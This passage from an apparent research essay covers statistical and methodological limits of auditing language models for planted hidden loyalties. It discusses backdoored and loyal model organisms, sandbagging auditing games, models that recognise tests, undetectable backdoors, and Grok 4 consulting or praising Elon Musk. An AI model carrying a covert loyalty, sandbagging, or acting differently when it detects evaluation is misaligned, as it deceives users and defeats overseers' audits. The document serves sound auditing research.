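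Holm's method can't correct for this because it requires the number of tests. The American Statistical Association states that valid conclusions require at least knowing how many analyses researchers conducted, and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agrees but considers this insufficient, since a valid p-value also depends on the analyses the researchers would have done with other data. An auditor could argue that an audit should report what it found, expected or not. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy for that view, but the auditor then has to give up the claim that chance would rarely produce such a result.

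### Explore first, then confirm

Banning exploration would be silly, because an auditor who doesn't know the principal has to look around. The remedy is to use different prompts for looking around and for testing:

1. Divide the scenarios into two sets before showing any to the model. Keep all answers to one scenario in the same set, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other.
2. Explore the first set freely, trying any names, conditions and scoring rules.
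3. Write down one hypothesis, with the favoured name, the control names, the activation condition, the scoring rule, the number of answers and the threshold for success. Save it somewhere that records the date.
4. Run that test once on the second set, with the company names hidden from the scorer.
5. If the test fails, treat the finding as a lead. Testing a revised hypothesis requires new prompts.

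A false hypothesis has a 5% chance of passing, however many names and scoring rules the auditor tried in step 2. An auditor who tests three hypotheses on the second set has to correct for three tests, not 40.

Repantis and colleagues measured how much the second set helps by shuffling the model's errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern they found was false. With 41 candidate properties, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, set to a 10% false discovery rate, produced at least one finding in 4.6% of the runs. Requiring confirmation on the second set cut this to 1.4%. For a looser screening method of their own, confirmation cut the rate from 23% to 8.5%. So confirmation helps a lot but doesn't fully make up for careless exploration.

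*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how AI systems decide complaints about banks, is a good example of step 3. Its researchers committed five plans and two amendments to version control before the data existed, and they label every claim as confirmatory, secondary, post hoc or exploratory. A written plan can still be changed. The researchers dropped a planned extension to 4,000 complaints and corrected a flawed statistical method, and they report both changes.

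The whole procedure can also run automatically. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compare a model with a modified version of itself. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference. A second one, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, uses that difference to tell the two models' answers to new prompts apart. The researchers tested the procedure on 36 personas they had added through instructions, and it recovered the persona in every run. A narrow loyalty would be much harder to recover because, unlike these personas, it is dormant most of the time.

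Confirming a pattern on fresh prompts only guards against chance. In another of their tests, Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a model, some about places, such as the capital of Albania. The edited model then kept drifting into Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics, and described entertainers as political figures. This pattern held up on fresh prompts, and an auditor looking for a loyalty to a foreign government could easily have mistaken it for one.

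The gap found during exploration is an unreliable basis for deciding how many answers the confirmation needs. An auditor needs about 40 answers per name for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 30 points, such as 70% against 40%, and about 170 per name if the true gap is 15 points. The double standard in the July participant's audit is the kind of lead that step 2 produces. Another auditor could write down the hypothesis and test it on new scenarios in an afternoon or two.

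### The cost of trying every combination

Confirmation is useful only if exploration comes across the right principal under the right condition. Lamerton and Roger describe a systematic search that pairs every plausible principal with every plausible activation condition, audits each pair, and compares how often the loyal behaviour appears. They give 20 conversations per pair with the auditing program Petri as an example budget, and call a sweep of even a moderately broad list "computationally prohibitive".

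The amount of testing required depends mostly on how many combinations of conditions the audit includes. Lamerton and Roger's condition combined two features, the user's extreme views and their benefit to the politician. A list of 25 simple conditions has 300 possible pairs, which makes 325 conditions in all.

| Principals | Conditions | Pairs to audit | Conversations, at 20 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
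| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 40 | 325 | 13,000 | 260,000 |
| 1,000 | 325 | 325,000 | 6,500,000 |

Running the base model through the same sweep doubles these numbers. Even the smallest sweep has 20,000 conversations, 200 times the 100 that Lamerton and Roger held with each of their main models. A person who spent three minutes reading each transcript would need 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. "Prohibitive" seems too strong for an AI company or a government running the sweep in the first row, especially if a language model does most of the reading. The word is fair for a hospital, and for almost anyone running the sweep in the last row.

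Twenty conversations per pair is also a small sample. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which examines audits of the brands that language models recommend, estimates that five samples per cell give less than a one in four chance of detecting even a large effect. In one subset of its data, 15 to 25 samples were enough for an 80% chance. But that is for a single comparison, and a sweep of 1,000 pairs will produce about 50 false hits at the 5% level. Suppose the model shows the loyal behaviour in 10 of 20 conversations for the right pair and in none of 20 for a control. The p-value is about 0.0004, which would be strong evidence in a single test but does not meet Holm's strictest threshold of 0.00005. If the other 39 names are fair controls, the auditor can solve this by pooling the conversations about them under the same condition.

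A worse problem is that testing the right pair may show nothing. Lamerton and Roger trained three further 7B models with the same loyalty. On conversations written to activate it, these models showed the loyal behaviour 55.5% to 64.5% of the time. In 100 Petri conversations with each model, it appeared three times in one model and never in the other two. All three times, Petri had been given both the principal and the condition. If Petri was given both in 20 of each model's conversations, as in the main audits, then a complete sweep would have tested the correct pair in all three models and found nothing in two of them.

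Lamerton and Roger suggest shortening the list to the most plausible principals and conditions. An auditor could also hold five conversations per pair and return only to the pairs that show any sign of a loyalty. This would miss 3% of loyalties that appear in half of conversations, but 44% of those that appear in 15%, the rate that 3 in 20 would imply.

### What zero hits rule out

If an auditor finds nothing in 30 answers, the 95% upper bound on the behaviour's true rate is 9.5%, assuming the answers are independent. At that rate, there would be a 5% chance of 30 clean answers in a row, because 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives a quick approximation of the bound. Getting it down to 1% takes 299 clean answers, and 0.1% takes nearly 3,000.

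Thirty answers are often not 30 independent trials. The zeros that Lamerton and Roger report for each fixed-prompt technique come from ten handwritten prompts, each sampled three times. If a prompt that fails to draw out the loyalty once will always fail, the second and third samples add nothing, and the bound for the remaining ten trials is about 26%. The true bound is probably somewhere between this and the bound for 30 independent trials, but the auditor can't tell where from these data. When questions come in related groups, statisticians normally use a clustered standard error, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* describes. That method uses variation in the answers to estimate how similar they are within each group, so it doesn't help when all 30 results are zero. An auditor who plans to collect 30 answers should therefore write a different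 prompt for each one.

Pooling all five techniques lowers the bound to 2% if the 150 answers are independent, and to 6% if each of the 50 prompts counts once. This limits how often such prompts draw out the loyalty, but it is very weak evidence that no loyalty exists.

A statistically insignificant gap between two names needs the same caution. Repantis and colleagues planted a pattern in simulated data that raised the error rate by 5 to 15 points, then checked how often their procedure confirmed it. With 115 to 160 examples, the procedure confirmed the pattern less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be at least 36 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time.

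### The prompts nobody tried

These bounds apply only to the kind of prompt used in the audit. The observed rate is roughly the share of prompts that meet the activation condition, multiplied by how often the model acts on its loyalty when the condition holds. If no prompt meets the condition, the auditor will see nothing even after a million prompts.

Sampling from ordinary use is better, but slow. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 meets the condition, and the model then acts loyally 70% of the time, as Lamerton and Roger's main models did on suitable conversations. An auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations has an even chance of missing the behaviour. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need to read about 4,300. They also have to recognise it.

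The choice of prompts can affect whether an audit finds any differences. Pope and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had modified to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 proposed differences from the original model survived testing. On prompts that ask the model to continue a text, often about a particular person, an average of 10 out of 50 proposed differences survived, and the modified model gave vaguer and less accurate answers. An auditor who had used only the prompts about personality and values would have reported that the modification had no side effects.

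Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, if secure digital signatures exist, someone who trains a model can give it a backdoor that no efficient test based only on queries can detect. Most cryptographers accept that assumption, but the theorem shows only what a determined attacker could build. It does not imply that ordinary fine-tuning produces such backdoors.

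Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if a model can learn a trigger rule from labelled training examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training. In Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. The argument seems to cover models like Lamerton and Roger's, whose loyalty came from example conversations. But it is of limited help to a behavioural auditor, because Kaneko's defender has the weights and a collection of inputs already marked as triggering or not, and the result concerns reconstructing a rule, not detecting that one exists.

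### Models that recognise a test

An audit can test the right condition and still find nothing if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, which suggests that later models may be better still. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied internally represent test prompts and deployment prompts differently.

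It is much less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, which they regard as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence on behaviour, which is mixed. In 2025, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so this is possible. But a 2026 study found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested, and another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently. At least one outside evaluator has withheld an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

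In a loyalty audit, test recognition weakens empty results more than positive ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, it will treat company A and company B alike and the gap between them will disappear. It is harder to see how test recognition could create a gap, as long as both versions of a scenario look equally artificial. Lamerton and Roger's Petri results for the three further models could be a mild case of the same problem, but a simpler explanation is that these models show their loyalty only in conversations that resemble the training data.

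Auditors can at least check how artificial their prompts look. Li and colleagues recommend reporting test recognition alongside safety evaluation results. In a loyalty audit, this would mean mixing the audit prompts with real requests and asking the model to tell them apart. If it can't do better than guessing, an empty result deserves more weight. A hospital could go further and build its audit from questions its staff have already asked, changing only the company's name.

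## From a favoured name to an installed principal

Even if a model's favouritism towards company X holds up on fresh prompts and is absent from the base model, it doesn't follow that somebody installed X as the model's principal.

One difficulty is that X fits many descriptions. It might be a large software vendor, an American company, a member of a trade association and the biggest customer of another firm. If training taught the model to favour companies that fit any of these descriptions, an audit that asks only about X will show a preference for X. The other difficulty is that people can cause a preference unintentionally, and the model's answers may look the same whether or not they intended it.

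### Rival explanations and how to separate them

At least five explanations fit the auditor's finding. Most of them differ in what the model should do in situations that the audit hasn't covered yet:

| Explanation | What to expect if it is true | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to X | X gets help that its closest rivals don't get, and more of it when X has more to gain | Compare X with its closest rivals, and vary what X stands to gain |
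| Loyalty to a category that includes X | Other members of the category get similar help, even invented ones | Rank other names by their resemblance to X beforehand, then see whether the favouritism fades with distance |
| Loyalty to something correlated with X, such as a party or industry | The help goes to the party or industry even when that hurts X | Write scenarios in which X and its party or industry want opposite things |
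| Side effect of unrelated training | The gentle answers continue where gentleness harms X | Reverse the stakes, and compare with a clean model that had similar training |
| Preference for X that nobody intended | The behaviour may match a loyalty to X exactly, but the training material favours X for some ordinary reason | Examine the training data and the records of who chose it |

The conflict scenarios take some thought to design, because most things that are good for X are also good for its industry. One option is a proposed safety rule that X already meets and its competitors don't. A model loyal to X should support the rule, while one loyal to the industry should oppose it.

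Testing a case where soft answers would harm X separates loyalty from a habit of speaking softly about X. If X's own board asks for a frank assessment of a product flaw, playing down the flaw would harm X, so a model loyal to X should be blunt. A model that has only picked up a gentle tone, perhaps from further training on business writing, will probably still play it down. The softened answers that the July participant describes would all have helped the target, so they fit both explanations.

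A control company that resembles X is best for ruling out legitimate differences in treatment. But if the loyalty is to a whole category, a similar company gets the same help as X, and the gap disappears. The auditor therefore needs some controls that resemble X and some that don't.

The last explanation in the table is the hardest to test. If thousands of X's press releases ended up in the training data because they were easy to collect, the model could learn to serve X's interests as consistently as if somebody had planned it. A narrow, private activation condition would be some evidence against an accident, but wouldn't rule one out, since accidental loyalties can be conditional too.

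### A loyalty that spread to other politicians

One of Lamerton and Roger's models shows how a loyalty can end up with a wider target than its trainers chose. Their main models learned from examples of the loyalty and from counter-examples in which the model refuses because the politician or the kind of user is wrong. They also trained a "positive-only" 7B model without the counter-examples. With the right politician and the right kind of user (an extreme supporter), it showed the loyal behaviour in 77% of 200 conversations. When an extreme user supported somebody else, it still did so in 19 of 100, a principal selectivity of 81%. The main 7B model made no such errors in 100 conversations.

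The 19 errors were unevenly spread over eight other politicians. One politician, B, had 9 errors in only 17 conversations. Another had none in 11 conversations, and the other six had error rates between 7% and 25%. Lamerton and Roger report that the errors were most common for politicians who resemble A and conclude that the model learned a loyalty to a category.

The data are good evidence that the model treats B much like A, but only weak evidence for a general rule that favouritism increases with resemblance. The rate for B is 53%, against 12% for the other seven politicians together. The p-value for that difference is about 0.0005, or 0.004 after correcting for the choice among eight politicians. Without B, the remaining differences could easily be chance. Lamerton and Roger don't name the politicians, so readers can't judge the resemblance. Their check of the automatic scorer also suggests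 the true number of errors was nearer 13 than 19.

Another unintended result was that the scorer recorded the loyal behaviour in 39 of 100 conversations in which an extreme user opposed A. Lamerton and Roger think the model had learned to respond to extreme content about A, whether or not it would benefit A. If the model really encouraged A's violent opponents, calling A its principal overstates its loyalty. There is some doubt that it did, because the published scoring instructions list encouragement of extreme acts on someone else's behalf as an edge case without specifying how to score it.

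An auditor who didn't know the principal could reach a seriously wrong conclusion about this model. Comparing A with the politician who had no errors gives 77% against 0%, which looks like a loyalty to A alone. Comparing A with B gives 77% against 53%, a gap of about two standard errors. An auditor who suspected B and used the politician with no errors as the control would find 53% against 0%, with a p-value of about 0.004, and might publicly name the wrong person.

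### Why a good fit is not enough

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described this kind of problem in 1906, when he argued that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction, the physicist also relies on theories about the instruments and on other background assumptions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or something else the physicist relied on is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. Duhem also doubted that an experiment could prove one theory by eliminating another, because a physicist can never be sure of having listed all the alternatives.

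In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the first point to knowledge in general. He held that people can keep believing any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. The general problem, called underdetermination, is that the evidence doesn't by itself determine which of several theories to accept.

Both of Duhem's points apply to a loyalty audit. If X gets no special treatment, an auditor who believes in the loyalty can blame the scorer, the choice of condition, or the model's ability to recognise a test. If X does get special treatment, every explanation in the table fits, and so may others the auditor hasn't thought of.

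The philosopher Deborah Mayo accepts that many theories can fit the same data, but denies that fit alone supports a theory. In her account, data support a claim only if they agree with it and come from a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have produced worse agreement if the claim were false. Passing such a test supports the specific claim it could have refuted, but doesn't automatically support a larger theory that includes that claim.

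Results from the positive-only model can put numbers on this. Suppose an auditor claims that a new model favours A but not politicians like A, and checks the claim with five conversations about B. If the new model had the same broad loyalty as the positive-only model, the chance of all five being clean would be only 2%, so this is a fairly severe test. If the auditor instead picks the politician for whom the positive-only model erred in 2 of 23 conversations, the chance under the same assumption is 63%. Passing that test is very weak evidence for the claim, although a report would show the same result.

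By this standard, Lamerton and Roger's evidence for the main 7B model is excellent. Even if its true error rate had been 13%, the chance of no errors in 100 conversations would be about one in a million, assuming the conversations are independent. But the evidence supports only the claim that the model distinguishes A from those eight politicians. A model that had learned to favour A by accident could have passed just as easily, so the result doesn't test whether somebody installed the loyalty. We know that somebody did because Lamerton and Roger say so.

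### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Within two days of Grok 4's release, it was obvious that the model favoured Elon Musk, and the argument was about why. xAI released the model on 9 July 2025. The next day, the researcher Jeremy Howard published an example in which he asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supports in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Grok 4 displays its reasoning, so he could see that it looked up Musk's posts before answering. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credits Howard as the first to document the behaviour and reports that 54 of the 64 citations in the answer concerned Musk's views.

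Others soon saw the same behaviour. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, a post on his weblog, reproduced it on the first attempt and traced the discovery back through Howard to an earlier user of X. The news agency AFP ran its own tests, reported in eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. When asked whether humans should colonise Mars, the model referred to Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main answer. When asked about the New York mayoral election, it considered whether a candidate's plans might conflict with Musk's vision. In most of AFP's tests, however, it didn't cite Musk.

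Somebody at xAI could have trained or instructed the model to follow Musk, or the model could have inferred that it should from its identity, since xAI built it and Musk owns xAI. Willison thought the second explanation more likely. He obtained the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation, and found no mention of Musk. For controversial questions, the prompt's instruction was to look for sources representing all sides.

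The wording also seemed to matter. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok 4 searched more widely and produced a long comparison of both sides. When another user asked the original question, the model looked for Grok's own earlier statements instead of Musk's.

On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation in a statement that Willison added to his post. xAI said that when asked for its opinion, the model would reason that as an AI it had none, and then search for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to require independent analysis. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) quotes an earlier note in the prompt, which said that following Musk was not the desired policy and that xAI was working on a fix to the underlying model. So xAI apparently thought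 the prompt was only part of the problem.

The wording test doesn't settle the question, because changing "you" to "one" would have had the same effect if somebody had deliberately trained the model to consult Musk whenever users ask for its opinion. It was also a single comparison, on a model whose answers vary from one run to the next. AFP's question about Mars fits the identity explanation a little less well, because it didn't ask what Grok itself thought. But Musk is an obvious person to look up on that subject, so this one example is only weak evidence against that explanation.

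A better test would have been to tell the model that a different company had built it, as researchers have done in studies of self-preference. If its searches had then switched to that company's owner, the result would have supported the identity explanation. Even then, xAI might have deliberately trained the model to agree with its owner, whoever that was, and the answers alone would not show whether the behaviour was deliberate or accidental.

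An accident still seems more likely. Anyone trying to hide a loyalty to Musk would probably not have let the model show users its searches of his posts. But this argument depends on what people at xAI would have done, which the model's behaviour alone can't establish. The origin of a later episode is unclear too. In November 2025 Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, and he blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning that users had manipulated the model. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* notes that he didn't explain how such straightforward questions could be adversarial.

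Collecting more answers doesn't remove the difficulty. *Corporate Loyalty* combined the results for three models from each of seven companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their makers' controversies more favourably than chance would explain, while those from Alibaba, Meta and Google did not. The study considers three causes:

- the company intended the bias;
- the bias was a by-product, for example of training on text written by employees;
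- the model itself developed a goal of protecting its maker's reputation.

The researchers say their tests don't show which is right. Differences between companies count against the idea that every model automatically favours its maker. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did the opposite, giving a lower probability that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035 when the post it was judging was about Google than when it was about another company.

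### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Researchers use "ground truth" to mean either what the trainers meant to install or what the model learned, and the two can differ. With an answer key, the auditor could look up the intended principal, but the key may be a poor guide to what the model learned unless the trainers also measured that.

The positive-only model has a broader disposition than planned. The key lists A as the principal and extreme supporters of A as the condition. An auditor who reported that the model also encourages supporters of B would describe its behaviour correctly but not match the key. The same is true of an auditor who described the condition as extreme views about A in either direction.

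The mismatch can also change during training. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor, in which one fixed phrase makes the model declare its love for A. At one point in training, the model also did this on 21% of inputs without the phrase, but by the end it did so on 1%. The intended trigger was the same throughout, but an auditor would have seen very different behaviour at these two stages.

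A disposition can also be weaker than planned. Three of Lamerton and Roger's models had a loyalty according to the key but almost never showed it in Petri's conversations. An auditor who found nothing there would have described the conversations correctly but missed the loyalty. Further training can also remove a planted behaviour without changing the record that it was installed. If an auditor then named A because A was the obvious suspect, the answer would match the key even though the model no longer favoured A.

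2vane's loyal model may be a subtler case. 2vane gave it decisions with two options and measured how strongly it preferred the one that favoured the principal. A regression separated a constant liking for the principal from any added preference when more was at stake. According to 2vane, the model had the liking but did not treat the principal's interests as a reason to act. If that is right, the training produced something closer to fondness than to the loyalty the trainer intended.

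A claim that somebody installed X as the principal has to be checked against a record of the trainers' intentions, and a claim that the model favours X against measurements of the finished model. Lamerton and Roger published both. If Alamerton's eventual key for sl-organism-a-7b contains only the intended loyalty, the July participant will learn whether the target was the intended principal, but not whether the double standard was real. It would be more useful to release the measured behaviour as well, including how the model treats names that resemble the principal, and to mark audits against both.

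### Evidence from outside the model's behaviour

The training data can reveal a principal more directly than the model's answers, because the examples may name it. Lamerton and Roger mixed the conversations that teach the loyalty with ordinary ones. They then took 100 conversations from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was, without mentioning loyalties in the instructions.

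| Share of loyalty conversations in the mixture | Conversations with the highest rating | Of these, loyalty conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Samples of this size should contain about 12, 6 and 3 loyalty conversations, so roughly a third to a half of them received the highest rating. That is good enough, because an auditor who finds one can search the rest of the data for the same name. Counter-examples would be especially strong evidence, since data in which a model helps A's extreme supporters and refuses everyone else's is very hard to explain as an accident.

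But these conversations were unusually easy to spot because they encouraged violence. Slightly generous business assessments of X would each look harmless, so an auditor would probably have to tally how often the data favour each company. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers may be able to craft data that escape monitoring entirely. Even when the data clearly favour X, they may not show who added them or why.

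Comparing the suspect model's weights or activations with those of its base model can show that training changed how the model processes text about X. Unlike waiting for the model to misbehave, this can work even when the activation condition is absent. 2vane found a difference in activations on prompts that never mention the principal. But 2vane needed the closely matched control model to attribute the difference to the loyalty, which an auditor with only the base model can't do. 2vane also found that the pattern for one principal didn't carry over to another, so an auditor using this method still needs a list of candidates.

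A record of who changed the model, when, and on whose instructions shows intention more directly than either kind of evidence. For example, Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that in February 2025, five months before the searches for Musk's views, users found an instruction in Grok's published system prompt to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it without asking for approval, believing it would help, and that Musk was not involved.

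The prompt shows that this favouritism came from a written instruction, but we have only the company's word for who wanted it and for whose benefit. The favouritism also wasn't a secret loyalty in the full sense, since anyone could read the instruction. But an auditor who had seen only Grok's answers in February and July would have found that the model gave Musk special treatment both times, and could not have known that one case came from an explicit instruction and the other possibly from none.

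Records can be incomplete. When xAI explained a series of antisemitic posts by Grok in July 2025, it blamed a system prompt containing a sentence about not being afraid to offend people. Willison looked for that sentence in the history of xAI's published prompts and didn't find it. He recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. For training, the equivalent would be a log of every dataset and training run, with the names of the people who approved them, kept where those people can't edit it. Without such a log, an investigator may have to rely on the suspect's own account.

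## How likely a detection is to be correct

Nobody can check an unverified detection directly, so its chance of being correct has to be estimated from how well similar audits do when somebody holds the answer key. Only a few such audits exist, and in most of them every model had something to find.

### Audits that somebody could mark

Three of four teams found the planted objective in Anthropic's blind auditing game of March 2025. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploited errors in reward models, the automatic graders that developers use to train chatbots. According to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the trainers invented 52 such errors, for example that graders give high marks to recipes containing chocolate, and taught the model that they were real. The auditors knew that something was wrong with the model but not what. After exploring it freely, they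 were told about one of its odd behaviours and had to explain the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause.

The three successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the errors, one of them after a single researcher had worked for 90 minutes. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. Its position was the closest to a behavioural auditor's, so the 75% success rate is weak evidence about audits that use outputs alone. The researchers warn against strong conclusions from four teams, and three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%.

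Detection rates also depend on the model. In the original study, having the model continue a text about "the assistant" revealed something about the errors in 11.4% of samples, and having it write the user's messages did so in 1.2%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and ran each method 100 times. Both rates were close to zero on the finished model. They didn't hold an auditing game, so we don't know whether human teams would have done better.

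The largest record comes from AuditBench, for which Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of human auditors. The agent audited each of the 56 models 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, about 11,600 audits in all. It ended each audit by submitting ten predictions of the hidden behaviour, and another language model checked whether any of them matched the answer key.

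The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a helper model write up to 100 text openings for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's internal activations did worse than the best behavioural tools. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

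How a model learned the behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Models trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on example conversations. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. With the best tool, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the easiest type, but on the hardest type no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

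One of the 14 behaviours resembles a conditional loyalty: the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely uncovered this. A tool that made the model write users' messages uncovered it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated people from different companies. An attacker's activation condition may not appear in generated messages as readily, but the method takes little effort and is worth trying on any suspect model.

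The AuditBench figures could overestimate or underestimate sensitivity for a real loyalty. They could be too high because the auditor is allowed ten predictions, and an auditor who publicly names ten possible principals has not found the real one. The averages also appear to include 12 models on which the researchers had tuned their tools. The figures could be too low because some of the models may not reliably show their hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against its control, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control did. Only 7 of the 13 passed, and an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six has not missed much.

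### The missing clean models

Every AuditBench target had a planted behaviour, as did the model in Anthropic's game. Success rates on such models measure sensitivity but give little information about the false-positive rate. An auditor who reported a hidden loyalty in every model would have a sensitivity of 100%, but the reports would be useless for telling which models have one.

AuditBench's procedure couldn't have measured false positives even if the collection had included clean models, because the agent has to finish with ten predictions and all ten would be wrong for a clean model. A side check gives some idea of how common false leads are. Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model search 11,060 audit transcripts for odd behaviours that nobody had planted. One was real and came from a bug in the training data. The others turned up less than 1% of the time when the researchers sampled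 about 17,000 more responses. A strange answer in a single transcript is therefore weak evidence about how the model usually behaves.

Lamerton and Roger audited clean models and counted zero detections with fixed prompts, but that count leaves out the false leads an auditor without an answer key would have to follow.

The most informative study with benign models is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), although it concerns a different hidden behaviour, sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers gave a team of three or four auditors five models, two of them sandbaggers and three benign. According to the researchers, earlier blind games of this kind had no benign models built to provoke false alarms.

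In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours for reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring internal activations. They relied mainly on the transcripts and prompts, so this phase was close to a behavioural audit. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Their stated probabilities that each model was sandbagging were:

| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
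|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

In the first phase of a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the auditors flagged all three benign models and one of the two sandbaggers. They wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the sandbagger they had missed. One in four of the models they flagged was a sandbagger, compared with two in five of all the models, so a flag from this team made sandbagging less likely. In the second phase the team classified two of the five models correctly. The Institute adds that prompts designed to make models admit to sandbagging didn't reliably distinguish the sandbaggers from the benign models either.

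These numbers are too small to give a usable false-positive rate, as Taylor and colleagues say. Three false alarms in three benign models are compatible with a true rate as low as 30%. The researchers also think the auditing team probably exaggerated its stated probabilities. The people who built the benign models were trying to fool the team. Baobab overused double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages in mid-reasoning, and Yew was a small model padded to look like a large one. A commercial model is unlikely to contain decoys, but it will have odd habits, and auditors who expect to find a hidden loyalty can easily read too much into them.

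### From a flag to a probability

Suppose an audit flags a model as secretly loyal. Let *π* be the prior, meaning the probability before the audit that the model is loyal. Let *s* be the audit's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model is loyal after the flag:

P(loyal | flag) = *πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

The top of the fraction is the probability of a correct flag, and the bottom is the probability of any flag. With a prior of 50%, a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the result is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. If the false-positive rate is 50%, the result falls to 55%, barely more than the prior.

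A low prior does even more damage. Imagine 1,000 deployed models, of which 10 are loyal. The audit flags 6 of the 10. It also flags 20% of the 990 clean models, which is 198. Only 6 of the 204 flags are correct, or about 3%. The table shows how the result changes when the sensitivity stays at 60%:

| False-positive rate | Prior 50% | Prior 10% | Prior 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 57% | 11% |
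| 20% | 75% | 25% | 3% |
| 50% | 55% | 12% | 1% |

A flag multiplies the prior odds that a model is loyal by the likelihood ratio, *s*/*f*. With a sensitivity of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the ratio is 3, meaning a loyal model is three times as likely to be flagged as a clean one. Raising a prior of 1% to 50% requires a ratio of 99, which at this sensitivity means a false-positive rate of about 0.6%. To demonstrate such a low rate, an auditor would need about 500 audits of clean models without a false alarm, and no published study comes close to that.

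Bayes' rule applies to empty results too. With a prior of 50% and the same 60% sensitivity and 20% false positive rate, a model that the audit doesn't flag still has a 33% chance of being loyal. If the sensitivity is close to zero, an empty result changes this probability little. Lamerton and Roger's fixed prompts for affordance level 2 missed all their loyal models, so an auditor who finds nothing with those prompts should remain about as suspicious as before.

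Nobody has measured the sensitivity or false-positive rate of the July participant's program, but estimating the false-positive rate doesn't require an answer key for the suspect model. The participant could fix a rule for what counts as a flag and run the program on 30 models that are almost certainly clean. If it flagged none of them, the 95% upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 9.5%. With a sensitivity of 60% and a prior of 50%, a flagged model would then have at least an 86% probability of having a hidden loyalty. The clean models should have had ordinary further training, since untouched base models may have fewer odd habits to confuse an auditor. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because it requires models known to have a hidden loyalty, and the available ones may not resemble the suspect.

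### Challenge models and deployed models

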